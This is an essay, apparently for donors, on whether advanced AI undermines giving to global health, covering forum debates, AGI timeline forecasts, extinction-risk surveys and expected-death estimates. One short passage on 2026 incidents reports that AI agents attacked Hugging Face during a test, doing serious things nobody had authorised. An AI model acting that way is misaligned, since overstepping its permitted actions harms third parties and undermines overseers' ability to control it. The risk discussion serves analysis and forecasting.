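Some people go further and argue that AI makes work on health, animals or nuclear war pointless. Two researchers who study how donors choose between causes heard this argument from potential funders and from people at an effective altruism conference who had begun to doubt their own projects. In 2025 they posted a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum to three versions of the argument.

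The researchers argued that even if a superintelligent AI with good aims will cure malaria in five years, it is still worth saving lives until then. They also thought that people who expect such an AI to make current work on malaria and factory farming unnecessary should explain how it would get past obstacles that intelligence alone can't remove. Excellent HIV drugs already exist, for example, but American political changes removed much of the funding and infrastructure that delivered them, and by one estimate this will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030. Malaria may be easier than most problems, since AI could help develop new drugs and no industry has an interest in making the parasite harder to kill. Factory farming is different because meat companies will also use AI.

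This reply is convincing for nets, because a drug invented in 2035 can't help a child who dies in 2027. It is less convincing for slow medical research, where AI might finish in months work that scientists now expect to take ten years. Funders of such research have to ask whether their grants would bring the result forward by much.

The pessimistic version is that misaligned AI will kill everyone, so other achievements won't last. The researchers replied that a nuclear war would also destroy much of what people are working on, yet almost nobody thinks all other work should stop until the risk of war is gone. Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in 1,000 from nuclear weapons and one in ten from AI. The higher risk from AI is a good reason to spend more on reducing it, but if the world avoids catastrophe nine times out of ten, work on health will usually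 have been worth doing. In the life-years example, the expected gain is still 50 years even when the risk is 20%.

Others argue that funders should save their money and wait, because AI will soon make current plans obsolete. The researchers accepted that much would change, but thought that some knowledge would last, such as what makes chickens suffer. If a funder has no idea whether AI will help or hinder its plan, the possibilities may cancel out and leave the plan as good as before. A field that stops work also loses its experts. And if AI is too unpredictable for anyone to plan health programmes, AI safety research should be just as hard to plan. This last point seems only partly right, because AI safety researchers can study the systems that cause the uncertainty.

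All three versions treat the arrival of advanced AI as a single event that decides everything else. The researchers thought it might instead be a long, uneven process. They cited Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that by the end of the century nuclear weapons would probably lead to human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy continued to matter.

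Commenters mostly accepted that other causes weren't useless, but one objected that showing malaria nets still do some good doesn't make them the best use of money. He believed that work on AI was usually far more important. The researchers had deliberately left that comparison out because it was too large for one post, but they doubted that AI was always more important. Another commenter worried that people would use such arguments to make small changes to what they already did, without asking whether they could do much more good elsewhere.

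The objection is correct, and it limits what a health funder can conclude from the post. A third commenter suggested that AI might lower the value of other work by 50–90% without making it worthless. If nets lost half their value, $1 billion of AI safety work would have to lower the risk of extinction by only one in 82,000 to match them, instead of one in 41,000. If they lost 90%, one in 410,000 would be enough. These changes are large, but guesses about what AI safety work costs per life saved vary much more, by a factor of about 350. For a donor who puts the risk at 20%, nets lose a sixth of their value, so her decision depends almost entirely on what she thinks AI safety can achieve.

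### Giving now or later

A donor who has settled on global health still has to decide when to give. In February 2025, ScienceMon, a biologist in his 30s, explained in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* why he was inclined to give to global health quickly. He had pledged part of his income to charity and did not have the skills to work on AI safety. He reasoned that if superintelligence went badly, he would not be alive to help anyone in 2040, and if it went well, nobody would need his help much by then.

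Caleb Maresca replied that AI might instead replace most human labour and leave billions of people without work or savings, while anyone who owned investments became much richer. A donor who had saved could then help many more people. In the same discussion, Cook guessed that money would probably stop being useful after superintelligence, because the most likely outcome was that humans would be dead or powerless. Even a good outcome might be too strange for anyone's savings to matter.

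We can put rough numbers on this disagreement. Suppose the donor can save lives today or invest the money for ten years at 5% a year, growing it by 63%. If the cost of saving a life stays the same, waiting is better only if there is more than a 61% chance that her money will still be able to save lives. If AI raises her return to 20% a year, she will have about six times as much money, and a 16% chance is enough. But if the cost of saving a life triples, as some people expect, waiting with a 5% return is worse even if AI never arrives, and waiting with a 20% return requires a 48% chance.

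The high returns would mostly come in futures where AI transforms the economy, the same futures in which Cook expects money to stop being useful. Maresca's case for saving therefore depends on a fairly specific outcome, in which AI makes investors rich, leaves many people poor and still allows private donors to help them. That could happen, but a donor who saved most of her money for it would be taking a risk.

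Jackson Wagner, another commenter, also thought saving everything for such a future was unwise. He had earlier criticised Cook's model, writing that a near-termist funder who expected AGI soon and responded only with fast welfare programmes "almost seems like parody". He thought the funder should try to influence what was coming. In 2025 he explained that he had been thinking of very large funders and admired individuals who gave to effective health charities. Cook agreed that spending everything at the last minute was "a bit silly", but still thought it made sense to give at a higher rate and save less. (Coefficient Giving later named rapid AI progress as one of its reasons for giving to global health faster.)

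Wagner expected the best time to influence AI to be either now or during the transition to more advanced systems, after which it may be too late. Many of the problems have few people working on them now, but it is hard to know which matter most. During the transition, the priorities should be clearer and donors richer, but many more people will be trying to help.

### How health funders could plan for AI

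Asked whether AGI timelines affected his decisions, an employee of the Against Malaria Foundation replied that they made no difference to his daily work. His job was to make net distributions more efficient and transparent, and AGI couldn't yet help with that. He and his colleagues did follow vaccines, new insecticides and *gene drives*, which spread a chosen gene through a wild mosquito population. He was sure AGI would affect net distributions once it arrived. Until then, he thought the right thing was to go on protecting as many people as possible. (He was speaking for himself, not the foundation.)

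This is a good answer for someone distributing nets, because nets wear out after two or three years and a funder can reconsider before each new campaign without having to predict the 2030s. It is less useful to a donor choosing between nets and AI safety, or to a funder of programmes that take 20 years to produce benefits.

Another participant in that discussion argued that health organisations should deliberately ignore AI, because they are a hedge in case it never transforms the world. This makes some sense, because a health charity that planned only for an AI revolution would fail people if none came. But a funder can prepare for both possibilities, which is a better hedge than ignoring one of them.

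In *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, Conrad (2026) argued that grantmakers outside AI should do more to prepare for AGI. Conrad, who funds alternatives to meat, thought there was at least a 50% chance of AGI or transformative AI within one to six years. Grantmakers in health and animal welfare were preparing for a large influx of money from AI companies' employees, but mostly not for AI itself. Conrad compared this to 2023 and 2024, when global health funders knew that Donald Trump had roughly an even chance of winning the election, yet few prepared for what he might do to American foreign aid.

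Conrad recommended looking for whatever would hold a field back if science suddenly moved much faster. For example, if AI could soon design cheap cultivated meat, getting regulators to approve it would become more valuable than funding laboratories. A similar argument in global health would favour the systems that deliver new medicines to poor countries, because new cures would be of little use there if nobody could distribute them. Conrad also thought some unconventional projects might do 10 or 100 times as much good as a funder's usual grants if AI arrived soon, but gave no estimates to support this.

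A commenter found it "very weird and confusing" to adopt such short timelines and not reconsider working in another field. Conrad agreed and was thinking about switching, but thought most grantmakers would probably stay because they knew their own fields best and an AI funder would do better to hire someone with AI experience. Conrad also admitted that adapting existing grants might still be a form of denial. Expertise is a good reason for a malaria specialist to keep working on malaria, but it doesn't apply to donors, who can move their money to AI safety much more easily than a grantmaker can change careers.

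In 2025, MacAskill proposed a compromise in which the effective altruism movement would take on more of the problems that advanced AI would raise, beyond technical safety, while continuing to work on global health. Some of this wider work could overlap with health. Wagner, for instance, suggested reforming clinical trials so that drugs developed with AI reach patients sooner, and making sure that people in poor countries get those drugs even if they can't pay.

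Such projects appeal to a donor who cares about present people because they could save lives in the futures where AI goes well and ordinary health programmes become less necessary. They would do little to prevent extinction, though, and nobody has yet estimated what they cost per life saved. MacAskill's proposal also leaves open how much money should go to each cause. A movement can support many kinds of work at once, but someone with a million dollars must still decide whether to spend the next dollar on bed nets, AI safety research or getting new medicines to people faster.

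## How soon transformative AI may come and how likely it is to kill people now alive

The chance that AI will kill a child whom a bed net saves this year depends on how likely transformative AI is to arrive while the child is alive and how likely it is to kill people once it has arrived. Forecasters disagree about both. Survey estimates of how likely future AI is to cause human extinction already account for the chance that such AI never comes, so a donor who multiplies them by the probability of arrival counts that uncertainty twice.

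### When forecasters expect it

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists when AGI would exist. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses a demanding definition of AGI as a system on sale that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have exceptional records of predicting events, also gave an 80% chance, but their median date was 2047.

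These dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the experts' answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050, 50% by about 2057 and 60% by 2065.

AI Impacts published its latest survey of AI researchers in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, reports that about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, leaving 1,580 usable responses. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. In its 2016 survey, that date was 2061. The sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list.

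The fastest of these forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project, a small group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This means roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely only on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

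| Forecasters | What they expect | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work, with no deliberate slowdown | About the end of 2027 |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | AGI | 2033 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | AGI on the demanding definition | About 2057 |
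| The same AI researchers, December 2024 | AI can do every occupation | 2098 |

Company leaders are closer to the top of the table. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. By October 2026 he had shortened this to two or three years, according to the Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He also admitted that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously.

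### Why the dates are decades apart

Two of the dates in the table, 2042 and 2098, come from the same survey. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation too, so the two dates should be close. AI Impacts doesn't know why they are 56 years apart. Donors who quote different dates may therefore be citing the same group of researchers.

Under a loose definition of AGI, some researchers think it already exists. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% said such a system already existed, while slightly more than half thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough.

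The Forecasting Research Institute's panel came closest to forecasting transformative AI, which is what matters to the donor, when members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Experts gave on average a 24% chance that it would reach level 9, alongside agriculture, and an 11% chance of level 10, alongside the rise of humans. That makes a 35% chance of a change at least as large as agriculture within 14 years, compared with about 20% for AGI by 2039. (The first figure comes from averages and the second from medians, so the real gap may be smaller.)

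The AI Futures Project forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as it could, but a donor needs to know what will happen. Governments may intervene, and the same panel later gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

The most important disagreement is about whether recent trends will continue. METR tests AI systems and measures their *time horizon*, which is the length of task they can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured in hours of skilled human work. The AI Futures Project used the trend in time horizons for its earlier forecasts but explained in August 2026 that it has serious weaknesses. Nobody knows what time horizon would be long enough for AI to replace a company's programmers, or whether any would be.

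It now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds programmers up. In the simplest version, the speed-up minus one doubles at a steady rate until programmers with AI work 20 times as fast as they would without it:

**Months remaining = doubling time × log₂(19 ÷ (current speed-up − 1))**

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that AI already doubled programmers' speed and that the doubling time was five months, a figure based partly on what employees said about their own productivity. His numbers put fully automated coding 21 months away, in about May 2028. If AI makes programmers only 1.2 times as fast today, the date moves a year later. If the doubling time is ten months instead, the date moves almost two years later, to early 2030.

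By November the group had shortened its timelines, mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with most of the speedup due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this happening by then at less than 4%. They should change their minds after a result their model made so unlikely, but they also have less reason to trust the new version. Lifland and colleagues call their analysis of what went wrong highly preliminary.

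In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam thinks such forecasts overestimate what AI can do outside tests. Test questions need answers that a computer can mark, so they leave out much of the messiness of real work. He points to data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The length of tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the well-known extrapolations predicted.

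Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. The AI Futures Project's new forecast relies heavily on Anthropic. Both could therefore be right about the companies they studied, and equally detailed figures from Anthropic would do much to resolve the disagreement.

### Who has predicted AI progress better

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which they predicted catastrophes and many nearer events. By the end of the century, the median superforecaster gave AI a 2.1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*. AI experts gave 12% and 3%. (A catastrophe meant the death of more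 than a tenth of humanity within five years.)

Some of the shorter-term predictions can now be checked. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Both groups expected much slower progress.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found a similar pattern over the following period. He compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters seem to have adjusted. In the 2026 panel, their dates are a little earlier than the experts', and they expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with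 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expect.

This record is a good reason to take short timelines more seriously, but it is weaker evidence about danger. Someone who failed to foresee AI winning gold at a mathematics olympiad could still be right that people will keep control of powerful AI. If the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction depended partly on AI arriving late, those estimates should rise, but nobody can tell by how much from an olympiad result.

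### Extinction, disempowerment and mass death

Newer estimates of catastrophe look more alike than they are, because the questions describe different disasters:

| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 2050 | 2% |
| The same panel | The same | 2100 | 5% |
| Four leading AI models, September 2026 | The same | 2050 | 6% |
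| The same models | The same | 2100 | 12.3% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | 10% |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |

The first four rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). A disaster that only just counted as a catastrophe would kill about 820 million people, a tenth as many as extinction. If we ignore people who will die of something else first, a 5% chance of such a disaster means 41 million expected deaths, compared with 410 million for a 5% chance of extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the median probability of extinction was a quarter of the median probability of catastrophe among experts, and about a fifth among superforecasters. If similar proportions apply to the panel, its 5% chance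 of catastrophe corresponds to about a 1% chance that AI kills everyone by 2100.

The AI researchers' median estimate of 10%, up from 5% in 2023, includes disempowerment that people might survive, so a donor can't convert it into deaths this way. Their average was 18%, and about a quarter of them gave at least 25%.

The panel's conditional forecasts are the most useful for her second probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* compares a world where AI remains a capable assistant in 2030 with one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance that AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% in the slow world and 5% in the fast one. By 2100, the figures were 2% and 10%. Both optimists and pessimists thought fast progress was more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less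 time to adapt.

Individual researchers give a much wider range of numbers. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams may think the risk is much lower if governments act.

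Agreement among AI models about the size of the risk adds little evidence. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) gave 241 models a question about extinction or disempowerment that AI researchers had answered in 2023. The middle 90% of the models' answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. The models had probably learned from published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, forecasters or experts. A donor who averaged the models' answers with the surveys might be counting the surveys twice.

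The public is less worried than the panel about smaller disasters. It gave a 35% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts, surveyed in late 2025, rated 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk as more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But in that study, $100 billion in losses could count as a catastrophe even if nobody died. The researchers also warned against adding up the probabilities because the risks overlap, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

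### Expected deaths among people now alive

We can now combine the two probabilities:

**Expected deaths = people now alive × chance that they live to see AI arrive × chance that it then kills everyone**

Under the fast forecast, transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 and otherwise arrives by 2036. About 97% of people now alive would still be living when it came. The slow forecast uses the expert panel's dates for AGI, including the 20% chance that it does not arrive this century. Under that forecast, the average person alive today has about a 59% chance of living to see it.

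The high risk is 20%, which is the chance worried experts gave of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 in a follow-up to the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports this estimate, along with the sceptics' 0.12%. The 20% may be too high here because it includes outcomes that people survive. The low risk is 0.5%, based on the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction. If they thought advanced AI had an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, their estimate implies a risk of about 0.5% given that it arrives.

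| | Low risk: 0.5% if AI arrives | High risk: 20% if AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast forecast** | 40 million | 1.6 billion |
| **Slow forecast** | 24 million | 970 million |

Expected deaths are 1.6 times higher under the fast forecast than under the slow one, but 40 times higher under the high risk estimate than under the low one. Even a disagreement over whether the risk is 2% or 10% would change expected deaths fivefold. Timelines alone would produce a gap that large only if the slow forecaster expected transformative AI in about 2098, when perhaps a fifth of the people alive today will still be living.

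Timelines matter more if the donor looks only at the near future. The panel gives about a 20% chance of AGI before 2039, while the fast forecaster is certain of it, so the fast forecast implies about five times as many deaths by then. Fast progress may also raise the risk itself. If the panel is right that it makes a catastrophe about five times as likely, a donor who adopts a shorter timeline should also assume a higher risk, moving right in the table as well as up.

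The table leaves out disasters that kill many people but not everyone. On the superforecasters' numbers, including them would raise expected deaths in the low-risk column by nearly half, even if each disaster killed only a tenth of humanity.

Malaria charities save 200,000 lives with $1 billion. To save as many with the same money, AI safety work would have to eliminate 1/120 of the risk in the cell with the fewest deaths, but only 1/8,000 in the cell with the most.

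### The incidents and discoveries of 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, during a test. Two months later, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). The attack gave him good reason to be more worried, because it was direct evidence that agents could do serious things nobody had authorised and that companies might not stop them in time.

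But we can't reliably estimate the probability that AI kills everyone from incidents like this. Insurers can estimate the risk of a large flood from records of smaller ones because they have data on many floods and know roughly how their sizes vary. Nobody knows how the frequency of break-ins relates to the probability of extinction, or whether the two would have the same causes. An incident can also lead governments and companies to take precautions. Some members of the expert panel expected warning events to prompt such precautions before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

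Harford is more hopeful about predictions of small disasters, which he thinks might help us understand the larger risks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's new project, AI models predict losses far short of extinction, and people can check these predictions within a few years. If forecasters who are good at predicting small AI disasters also gave similar estimates for extinction, their estimates would deserve more weight, though they would still be guesses about a different kind of event.

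Scientific discoveries mostly affect the first probability. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers from 1859. The proof contained more than 17 million lines of computer-checkable mathematics and passed a series of independent technical checks within a week, although the institute that offers a prize for it had not yet recognised it. Inc. Russia reports that after this and other results, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. That is a reasonable response to the proof. However, the proof is no evidence either way about whether an AI system would seek power over people, because a system can be brilliant at mathematics without doing so.

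### What a risk estimate leaves out

The Normal Tech newsletter's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that probabilities of extinction from AI look more scientific than they are. Forecasters can justify an election forecast with polls and past elections, but nobody has a validated method for estimating the chance that AI kills everyone. The piece compares such estimates to a claim that there is an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, which readers would ignore until they were given evidence.

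This is a strong reason to distrust any single figure and to ask policymakers to explain the reasoning behind costly decisions, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. A donor still has to decide where to give, and she can at least check whether her choice would change if she used a different cell of the table.

A donor can't work out what a donation would achieve from the level of risk alone, even if she knows it exactly. If there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, that might be because companies are neglecting cheap tests that would catch most dangerous systems, or because the problem is too hard for anyone to solve in time. In the first case $1 billion could save a great many people in expectation, but in the second it would save almost nobody.

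Forecasters can ask conditional questions, such as how likely a catastrophe is if spending on AI safety doubles. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists such questions among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. The answers are easy to misread because funders may double their spending after learning that AI is more dangerous than they thought. A forecaster might therefore reasonably predict a higher chance of catastrophe if spending doubles, even if the extra money reduces the risk. A donor needs to know how the extra money would change the risk if everything else stayed the same.

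The study of 272 experts came a little closer to this by collecting two sets of ratings for each risk, one if current trends continued and one if people took reasonable, cost-effective precautions. With those precautions, the number of risks that experts rated above 10% fell from 18 to five. But the experts were judging what a broad set of measures would achieve against disasters that might kill nobody. We can't tell from their answers how much an extra $1 million would add to those measures or lower the chance of extinction.
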